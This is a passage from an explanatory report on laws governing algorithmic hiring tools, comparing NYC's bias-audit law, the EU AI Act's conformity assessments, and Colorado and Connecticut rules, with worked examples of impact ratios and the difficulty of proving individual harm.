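An employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. The employer can put it in a job posting, send it by post or email, or place a general notice on its website.

An applicant may ask for a human to read his application, but the employer may refuse. The law says the notice must "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation", but the city's rule adds that nothing in it requires an employer to provide an alternative process. Summaries of the law disagree on this point. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process or a reasonable accommodation. A disabled applicant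 may have a stronger claim to an accommodation under other laws.

An applicant can also write to ask what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them. If this information is not already on the website, the employer has 30 days to answer. The law does not give applicants the right to see their scores or to learn why they got them.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use and each failure to give notice is a separate violation. At one violation a day, an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe about $547,000. That would be a serious penalty for most employers if they expected the city to impose it.

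### The search for audits

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the documents that the law requires (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). Each student acted as a job seeker and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The sample contained 391 employers, drawn at random from a list of mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates.

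The students found audit reports from 18 (5%) of the employers they checked and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers that had jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The researchers had put employers with known audits on their original list, so the true rate among similar companies could be lower. But the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emailed to people after they applied.

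The study cannot show whether the 95% of employers with no posted audit broke the law. Such an employer might not use hiring software, or might use it in a way that the rule does not cover. It might also be waiting for an auditor, hiding a bad result or unaware of the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but cannot tell whether one with no posted audit has failed to comply.

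Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' inquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Neither the researchers nor job applicants could check any of these answers.

After removing duplicates, the researchers had 13 reports that employers had posted, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, auditors told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer's report, which showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, disappeared from its website before the students began. This evidence does not prove that employers hide bad audits, and the employer that removed its report may have stopped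 using the tool, but it is a good reason not to treat the published ratios as typical.

### Inside the published audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so the team spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, leaving the earlier results available only to people who had saved a copy.

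The team found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. They came from 31 organisations and covered tools from 22 vendors. About 2% of the 500 largest American companies had a published audit, though more than 98% use software to manage applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke it.

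These audits look less reassuring than the early ones, since 53% of them contain at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference arises because this figure counts audits, while Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios and found that 9 of 386 were low. A full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio independently had a 9-in-386 chance of being low, about 42% of full audits would include at least one low ratio. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

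Missing data make even the acceptable ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. DCWP forbids auditors to infer people's race, which ORCAA did in Washington using names and addresses. The ban avoids errors from inference, but it limits the auditor to applicants who reported their race.

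Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants of unknown race. If all of the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between

s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x)

The first figure assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the second assumes that it selected all of them. Dividing each figure by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

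The city's rule includes an invented example in which a tool selects 170 of 390 black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants. The published summary gives the impact ratio as 0.84. A note below the tables mentions another 250 applicants whose race or sex is unknown. If all of them were black, the selection rate for black applicants would be between about 27% (170/640) and 66% (420/640), depending on how many of the 250 were selected. The white rate is about 52%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

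Among the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 by this method. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption is deliberately extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

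### How the rules shape the results

Some of the weaknesses come from careless auditors, and others come from following the rules. As an example of carelessness, 86% of the audits omitted the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.

One such rule lets an employer rely on an audit that combines many companies' records, as long as it contributes its own or has never used the tool. Pooling helps small employers, which might otherwise never have enough applicants for a meaningful test, but it can also hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose one employer's settings lead the software to select 40 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.25. Across the other employers in the pool, the software selects 270 of 900 men and 270 of 900 women. The combined totals are 310 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women, so the first employer can publish a ratio of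 0.90.

Many of the real reports gave no way to tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted them. Gerchick and colleagues also found "silent duplicates", reports from different companies that contained many identical results. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share the same underlying analyses. Pooled data could be an innocent explanation, but someone applying to JetBlue would not know whether the figures described JetBlue.

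Another problem with the scoring rate is that employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply, that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that men average 2.8 points more than women. About 111 men and 89 women score above the median, so the auditor reports a ratio of 0.80. But the recruiter has time for only the top 40, who will be about 25 men and 15 women. The ratio at the recruiter's cutoff is therefore 0.60, but the law does not require anyone to calculate it.

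Auditors used test data in 16% of the reports. Some of these audits were close to meaningless. One generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such scores don't depend on sex or race, so they will tend to suggest that the software treats groups alike even if it doesn't. Another audit used data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

The 2% exclusion mostly affects indigenous people. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20% of impact ratios because of the exclusion. It has a sound statistical basis, since ratios for a handful of applicants vary widely by chance. But in the city's example of a tool that selects applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is for 17 Native American women among 2,571 applicants, and an auditor could leave it out.

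The law sets no pass mark, but some auditors set their own. One declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Critics fear this kind of audit-washing, and the law leaves room for it by requiring a ratio without specifying how to interpret it.

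### The Comptroller's test calls

DCWP relies mainly on complaints to find violations. In its guidance, it asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of what they suspect. Someone whose employer illegally gave no notice would struggle to identify the tool, or to know there was anything to complain about.

The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits government agencies, examined this system from July 2023 to June 2025 and published its findings in December 2025. It interviewed officials, reviewed documents and called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of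 breaking the law. They add that real complaints were extremely rare and that DCWP had not tried to find out why.

The Comptroller's office also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies with published audits. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. DCWP had made little use of its formal investigative procedures or of the experts in the city's technology office.

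The 17 violations are only potential, and some companies may have had more than one, so the number of the 32 companies that broke the law may be lower than 17. The comparison is still damaging to DCWP because both reviews covered the same companies. These employers had all accepted that the law applied to them and had posted something. The review did not cover employers that posted nothing, and the more serious violations may be among them.

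DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had focused on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and loses most of them would see little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints, closer reviews of audits and checks on whether employers renew them every year. It declined to study why there are so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and conducted the HireVue audits with duplicate results, so they have an interest in telling employers to expect stricter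 enforcement.

The department has since appointed a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, says he has more money, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. It includes algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. These changes make fines under Local Law 144 more likely, though the department's priorities also include hidden fees, subscriptions and personalised prices.

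### Separating the causes

Critics blame the law's poor results on its narrow definition, employers' freedom to decide that it does not apply to them, its reliance on complaints, and its lack of a pass mark. Fixing one of these faults might achieve little without fixing the others.

One public comment on DCWP's proposed rules in 2022 asked the city to remove "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the law's definition of covered tools and to give more examples of exempt tools. The city kept both terms, but it also kept the test of how much weight the employer gives the output. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result.

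Even with a wider definition, the city would still depend on employers to apply it honestly, because they do not have to tell the city which tools they use or why they consider them exempt. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool. The agency could then see who had registered, but it would have to investigate to find employers that should have registered and had not. Requiring employers to declare exempt tools too would help with that, but it would mean more paperwork for employers that have done nothing wrong.

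Complaint-driven enforcement is a separate problem. Wright and colleagues wrote that DCWP cannot investigate on its own initiative under the law. The Comptroller concluded that it can, and nothing in the law's text requires a complaint first. WilmerHale adds that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If the Comptroller is right, the city could stop relying on complaints without changing the law. The review of 32 companies is the clearest evidence that enforcement matters in its own right, because neither the narrow definition nor employers' discretion can explain violations by companies that had already published audits.

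Because the law sets no pass mark, a bad ratio changes nothing, and this can also discourage employers from publishing one. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and the law offers no protection in return. If it posts nothing, it risks a fine that the city has seldom, if ever, imposed. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025. A company's lawyers might therefore rationally advise it to keep a bad audit private.

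A pass mark could make this worse if the city added it without better enforcement, because an employer with a bad result would then also lose its software. The mark would also be hard to set. If every ratio had to reach 0.8, more than half of the published audits would fail, in some cases because of a few applicants in a small group. A rule like the draft for Colorado's life insurers, which counts a gap only if it is both statistically significant and large, would avoid many of those failures but would seldom protect small groups.

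Nobody can say how much each fault contributes, because nobody knows how many employers in New York use tools that the law covers. A survey backed by subpoenas could provide that number.

### In the law's defence

Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and its supporters can fairly say that it created knowledge. Outsiders can now compare results from 22 vendors that used to keep such figures to themselves. Gerchick and colleagues have published their dataset and the code behind it. Much of the criticism of the law relies on documents that exist because of it. Those documents reveal faults that other legislators can avoid, such as scoring rates based on the median.

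The law also gave auditors regular work. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing organisations, three of which produced more than half of the reports. Wright and colleagues severely criticise the law's design, but think its most likely benefit is that it forces employers to measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. The company that stopped using such tools in New York is weak evidence of this, because it is only one company's reply to an email.

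Hiring might not become fairer if many employers went back to human recruiters, whose selection rates nobody has to audit or publish. An applicant who reads a ratio of 0.75 for the software and asks for a human reviewer does not know whether the human's ratio is 0.9 or 0.5. Wright and colleagues therefore suggest requiring employers to report on the alternative as well, which would give the public part of the comparison that O'Neil's parallel run would give the employer.

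Employers may also fail to keep up the audits. The law requires a new audit every year, but of the 25 reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found, only 13 had been followed by one from 2024 by the time the researchers stopped collecting. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the software or posted their audits late.

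## Assessments before use in European and American state law

New York City makes employers publish an audit of their hiring software but lets them use the software whatever the audit finds. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets a much stricter rule. Companies will not be allowed to sell hiring software in the EU until they have established that it meets the Act's requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. They will usually carry out this assessment themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for hiring software until 2 December 2027. Among American states, Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required assessments but repealed it before it took effect, and Connecticut chose to require only notices to applicants.

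### Is the software high-risk?

Suppose the employer with 400 applicants has an office in Dublin, and a vendor wants to sell it ranking software. The Act calls the vendor a provider, meaning a company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. An annex lists eight areas that include such systems, among them education, law enforcement and employment. Under employment, it lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

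A vendor can avoid the label if its software poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts résumés into a common format might qualify. Ranking software would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

A vendor that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before the software goes on sale and register it in an EU database. The law firm Freshfields reports that the European Commission proposed dropping this registration duty, but the proposal was abandoned during the negotiations over the Omnibus. Unlike New York City, European authorities will therefore have a list of vendors that claim the exemption and can ask each one for its reasons. They will still not hear from a vendor that wrongly thinks its product falls outside the eight areas altogether.

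An employer can also become a provider without meaning to. If a recruiter gives the 400 applications to a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking, the employer may have turned the chatbot into a high-risk system and taken on the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's maker must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give the employer access for testing. The maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use might therefore leave the employer with duties it has no practical way to fulfil.

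### The vendor's evidence

The vendor of high-risk software must manage the software's risks for as long as it is in use. The vendor must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. It must then reduce those risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, it must test the software against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance.

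The Act does not specify the thresholds. The software that put 30% of men and 21% of women in its high tier has an impact ratio of 0.70. Its vendor would have to make changes if it had set itself a minimum of 0.80, but not if it had set a minimum of 0.65 and could argue that this was appropriate for the job. The Act also sets no figure for accuracy. It requires an "appropriate" level, and the vendor must state in the instructions what level it measured.

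Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The vendor must also look for biases in the data that could lead to illegal discrimination, which is difficult without knowing people's race or whether they have a disability. European law normally restricts the use of such sensitive information. The AI Act allows it for detecting and correcting bias when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, but the vendor must delete the information once it has corrected the bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to employers that use the software, though it does not oblige them to look for bias. A European vendor therefore has less excuse for gaps in its data than an American company would have under the 2025 Senate bill, which allows a company to explain such gaps in writing. However, the European vendor still cannot make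 applicants answer questions about their race.

All of this goes into the technical documentation, which describes the software's design, data, tests and limitations. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The vendor also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for tasks such as testing, record-keeping and dealing with faults.

### Who does the assessing

For hiring software, the vendor then checks its own work. *Article 43*, which the European Commission reproduces online, prescribes this "internal control" for seven of the eight areas, all except biometrics. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out three checks. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the software meets the requirements. It also verifies that the way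 it developed the software, and its plan for monitoring it after sale, match the documentation. None of these checks requires a new test or an outside reviewer.

If the vendor is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. It then registers the software in the EU database and may start selling it. The entry includes the declaration and the instructions for use, so a job applicant should be able to look up the accuracy that the vendor claims, but will not see the test results behind the claim.

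Some other systems may need assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. These include biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance by their faces. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are official technical standards for meeting the Act's requirements, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise a notified body must examine their quality management system and technical documentation.

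The other group is AI safety components in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. These follow the procedure in the product law, which often involves a notified body. The Omnibus clarifies that adding AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body if the product law lets it rely on harmonised standards instead.

When standards are late, these rules require a company selling facial recognition to get an outside assessment, because it has no standards to apply. A company selling hiring software still assesses itself, even though it has less guidance on what would count as passing.

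There are practical reasons to let vendors assess themselves. They know their own products, and notified bodies would need many more AI specialists to examine every hiring tool, credit model and exam-marking program in Europe. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Outside assessment would not remove the conflict of interest, since the vendor can choose any notified body and normally pays its fee. Biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities are an exception, because a public authority acts as the notified body.

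### After the sale

The vendor must collect information about how the software performs in use and report serious incidents to the authorities. It must also repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. However, if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the vendor planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A vendor that retrains its model every month might therefore assess it once and describe the future retraining in the documentation. This would avoid eleven assessments a year, but the vendor would be vouching for models it had not yet trained.

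The employer has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the software, monitor how it works and tell applicants that it is in use. Public bodies, and some private organisations such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, but an ordinary private employer does not have to. Nobody is therefore obliged to test the ranking software with this employer's settings on its applicants.

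National authorities can demand the documentation and order a vendor to repair or withdraw its software. The Omnibus gives this work to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The AI Office would therefore supervise a hiring tool that a leading AI developer built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's tool built on the same model.

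### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The duties for hiring software and other stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 but will now begin on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices move back by a year, to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat this as a broad pause, since other parts of the Act already apply.

In the Omnibus, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay. The first is that harmonised standards, official guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were all late. The second is that keeping the original date would have raised the cost of compliance too much. Standards matter to companies because a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC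 for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but in July 2026 the Omnibus still described them as delayed. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission still had only draft guidelines that summer on which systems are high-risk.

This is a fair argument for some delay. Without standards, a small vendor or its paid consultant would have to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, and if its country had no authority in place, nobody would check the answer. But vendors can do some of what the Act requires without standards, such as documenting their data and comparing selection rates for men and women. American lenders have tested for discrimination for decades. The institutions that were late were mostly public or semi-public bodies, and job applicants bear much of the harm from waiting for them. The new dates are at least fixed, so the duties will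 begin even if the standards are late again.

A stronger objection concerns software that is already on the market. The Act's high-risk rules will not apply to a system sold before the new date unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that selling one copy before then is enough to exempt later copies. A vendor that sells its first copy on 1 December 2027 may keep selling the same system to new customers for years without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches identical software the next day must complete the full assessment. Of the exempt systems, only those meant for public authorities must eventually comply, by 2 August 2030.

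The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives vendors 16 more months to qualify for it. It also gives them a reason to leave old software unchanged, since improving it could make all the duties apply at once. But many vendors update their products too often to benefit for long. How many keep the exemption will depend on whether authorities treat retraining a model as a significant change in its design.

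### Colorado's repeal

Colorado came closer to the European approach than any other American state. Its 2024 AI Act covered high-risk systems in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act would have required impact assessments, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) adds that it created a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Even this Act would not have required anyone to get permission or reach a pass mark.

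Colorado's Act never took effect. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the governor had reservations when he signed it, and attempts to amend it in 2025 failed. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state moved the start from February to 30 June 2026 and that, after a federal lawsuit, the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. Goodwin attributes the change to worries about overregulation and cites the federal government's campaign against state AI laws as one sign of them. Another sign was the EU's agreement that same month to delay its own AI Act.

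The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay it. The law covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision and affects the outcome. This definition is much wider than New York City's. If a software score and a written test each count for 50% of a hiring decision, Colorado's law covers the score but New York City's does not.

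Under this law, the applicant ranked 212th would learn much more than he does now. A notice would tell him in advance that the employer uses such software. Within 30 days of rejecting him, the employer would have to describe in plain language what part the software played. He could then ask for the software's name and version, its developer, and the types and sources of data it used. If the software had misread his employment dates, he could have them corrected, but would have no right to correct the score.

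He could also ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the software, must look at the original evidence and may not simply defer to the score. This is more than New York offers, but the employer must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If all 360 applicants whose applications the recruiter never read asked for a review, she would need 30 hours at five minutes each. The employer bought the software to avoid this work and could plausibly call the reviews unreasonable.

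The law does not require anyone to test the software. A developer must tell its customers about "known limitations" and known risks, but if it has never compared results for older and younger applicants, it does not know of any disparity to disclose. The duty therefore does nothing about the deliberate ignorance that O'Neil complains about.

Only the attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties and consumer rights. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the budget year when the law takes effect, assuming it would need two-fifths of one employee's time. If no more staff time is available, enforcement will probably depend on complaints, as it has in New York, though applicants will at least have better information for their complaints.

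### Insurance tests without a method

Colorado has a separate, older law for insurers. According to a summary on JD Supra, it forbids them to use outside consumer data, or models based on such data, in ways that discriminate unfairly by traits such as race, sex and disability. Insurers must also set up a framework for managing these models, including tests for discrimination. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the state extended this duty from life insurance to car and health insurance in October 2025.

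Colorado has still not told insurers how to test. In September 2023 it published a draft rule for life insurers that used two limits, statistical significance and five percentage points. Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) notes that the life insurers' trade association answered with its own draft in June 2024. When insurers asked that autumn what to write about testing in their annual reports, the state replied that they could leave it out until the state adopted a rule. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* shows that the state reissued this waiver on 10 June 2026, by then for car and health insurers as well.

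An insurer can therefore report to the state every year on how it governs its models without reporting whether they discriminate. The general prohibition still applies, and the regulator can ask for evidence that an insurer is managing its models properly. But the insurance law's central requirement, a test for discrimination, has no official method yet, so two insurers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, as the Washington audit showed. Colorado's new law on automated decisions exempts insurers' ordinary business because the stricter insurance law already covers it, so insurers' customers don't get the new right to an explanation.

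### Connecticut's notices

Connecticut's governor signed *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) in May 2026. Its notice requirements apply to hiring software that employers start using on or after 1 October 2027. Before making a decision, an employer must tell the applicant the software's trade name and purpose, what kinds of personal data it analyses, where the data come from and how the software will assess the data. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers who advise companies on the Act, point out that it does not require a risk assessment or use the term "algorithmic discrimination". The Act also gives rejected applicants no new right to an explanation or a human review.

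A separate, stricter bill before the legislature would have required regular bias audits by independent auditors, but LegiPlex's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections For Employees* (2026) lists no action on it after 17 April 2026.

The law that passed gives employers one incentive to test. Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot defend themselves against a discrimination complaint by blaming the software. But a court or the state's human rights commission may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good, recent and broad the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. Testing can therefore produce evidence in favour of an employer that fixes the disparities it finds and against one that ignores them.

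This is a better incentive than New York's law provides, but it may still be weak, since an employer that expects no complaints has little reason to pay for a test.

### Would any of these laws satisfy O'Neil?

The table compares the laws with O'Neil's demand that companies use only algorithms that have passed an audit.

| Law | Who must assess | When | Standard | Who sees the result | Does a bad result bar use? |
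|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, hiring software | Vendor | Before sale, from 2 December 2027 | General requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy | Authorities on request; the public sees a declaration | Yes, but the vendor decides whether it passed |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems that do not fully apply standards | Notified body | Before sale, from 2 December 2027 | The same general requirements | Vendor and authorities | Yes |
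| Colorado, automated decisions | Nobody | – | None | – | No |
| Colorado, insurance | Insurer | During use | No unfair discrimination; no official test yet | State regulator, which has waived reports on testing | Unfair discrimination is illegal, but no test result triggers a ban |
| Connecticut, hiring software | Nobody | – | None | A court or commission may consider voluntary tests | No |

The European rule for biometric systems comes closest to O'Neil's proposal. A provider may not sell a system until an outside organization, called a notified body, certifies it. However, the notified body applies broad requirements instead of the explicit, testable rules that O'Neil wants lawmakers to write. Colorado's draft for life insurers contained such a rule, but a failure would have led to an investigation instead of an automatic ban, and the state has not adopted it.

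The EU forbids the sale of hiring software that fails its assessment, but it lets the seller carry out that assessment. O'Neil would probably not call this an audit. Even so, if a European vendor has never checked its training data for bias, an authority can order it to stop selling the software without first finding an applicant whom the software harmed. In the United States, an applicant who suspects discrimination usually has to find the evidence himself.

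## How a finding of harm becomes a penalty

An American company does not automatically pay a penalty for a bad audit result. Someone has to detect the harm, show that it breaks a law, obtain the company's data, find an enforcer or a lawyer willing to act, and prove that the software caused the harm. A court or a settlement must then compensate the people affected and stop the company from repeating the harm. A case can fail at any of these seven steps. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about 8% of harmful systems would lead to both compensation and a lasting change.

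### Repairs without a penalty

Publicity can sometimes get a harmful product fixed without a lawsuit. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Dark-skinned women made up 21% of these faces, compared with 4.4% in one standard collection of test photographs.

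*Gender Shades* found that software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misjudged the gender of between 20.8% and 34.7% of dark-skinned women and at most 0.8% of light-skinned men. Each company could still truthfully have advertised an overall accuracy of between 88% and 94%. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test that August and added two companies that the first study had not named:

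| Company | Named in the first study | Error on dark-skinned women, 2017 | Error on dark-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after only 66 days. This is good evidence that they could fix much of the problem quickly once they wanted to, but weaker evidence that being named made the difference. Nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos, which the first study did not name, performed in 2017, and they may have been improving too. The first study also described its photographs in enough detail for a company to rebuild the collection and tune its software to it. It tested software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task from recognising a face. When the US standards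 agency NIST later tested software that compares two faces, it found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for black and Asian faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

No law required the software to be equally accurate for everyone, so the companies paid no penalty and nobody received compensation. The method also needs a product that outsiders can test and a company that cares about its reputation. Anyone could buy access to these programs and test them with photographs, but a rejected job applicant can't get that kind of access to the software that ranked him.

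### Harm to a group and proof for a person

A job applicant would struggle to win her own case even with an audit that found bias in the hiring software. O'Neil told SuperDataScience that most harm from algorithms is "statistical harm". Hiring software may be biased against women, she said, but an employer could still have passed over any particular woman for a valid reason.

The invented employer's software selected 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women for interviews. If the women were equally qualified, selecting them at the men's rate would have given them 90 more interviews, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap that large. But nobody can tell which 90 of the 790 rejected women should have been selected. The probability that any one of them should have been is 90/790, or about 11%. In a civil case, she normally has to show that her claim is more likely true than not,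 which means a probability above 50%.

Write q for the men's selection rate and r for the women's, and assume that the bias never helps a woman. The probability that a rejected woman lost her interview because of the bias is

(q − r)/(1 − r)

This probability is largest when r is zero, when it equals q. So even if the software rejected every woman, each could show only a 30% chance that she would otherwise have got an interview. If an employer selects fewer than half of the men, no rejected woman can reach 50% with these figures alone. She would need other evidence, such as a much better record than the men it selected.

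A class action, in which many people sue together, avoids part of this problem. The court can estimate what the whole group lost and divide the money. If a lost interview is worth $5,000, the 90 interviews are worth $450,000, or about $570 for each rejected woman. Most of the 790 would receive money for an interview they would never have got, and the women who did lose one would receive far too little. But the employer would pay for roughly the harm it caused. The employer would dispute the estimate. It could argue that it had time for only 510 interviews, in which case equal rates would have given women 255 of them, and the loss would be 45 interviews instead of 90.

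US law can also shift the burden of proof. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a case about deliberate discrimination, the Supreme Court held that once the government has proved a general practice of discrimination, the employer must show it had a lawful reason for rejecting each individual. But plaintiffs first have to be allowed to sue as a group. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Court refused to let about 1.5 million women do so, partly because thousands of local managers had decided their pay and promotions.

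O'Neil now helps lawyers for parents whose children killed themselves after talking to chatbots. She says technology companies often raise this kind of objection, that the person would have come to harm anyway. She therefore looks for data showing the same pattern among many people in a similar situation. Such a pattern makes coincidence less plausible, though a jury must still decide the case of one child.

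### Two cases in which a state had the evidence

The payday loan case shows how much easier this is when the state has the company's records. While writing *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil worked for the Illinois attorney general on a case against a lender that made borrowers buy insurance she calls fake. By her account, Illinois limited interest to about 36% a year, but the insurance pushed the effective rate above 500%.

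A modest fee can do this on a short loan. Suppose a woman borrows $100 for two weeks. At 36% a year, she owes $1.38 in interest. If she also has to pay $18 for insurance, the loan costs her $19.38. A year has about 26 two-week periods, so the annual rate is about 505%.

Under questioning, none of the lender's employees seemed to remember how the business worked, so O'Neil reconstructed the lender's rules from data the state had. She also showed that the product did not really act as insurance, because it was never used. A graph of the harm convinced the judge, the company settled, and O'Neil helped work out what it owed its customers. Each borrower's account showed the fee she had paid, so nobody had to guess who the victims were, as a court would have to with rejected job applicants.

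The case did not bring lasting change to the industry. O'Neil wanted every lender to report her measure of harm each quarter, like a financial statement, but no such rule followed. She says the measure is "just completely gone forever" unless another attorney general hires her for a similar case. That state would then have to collect new data and persuade another judge.

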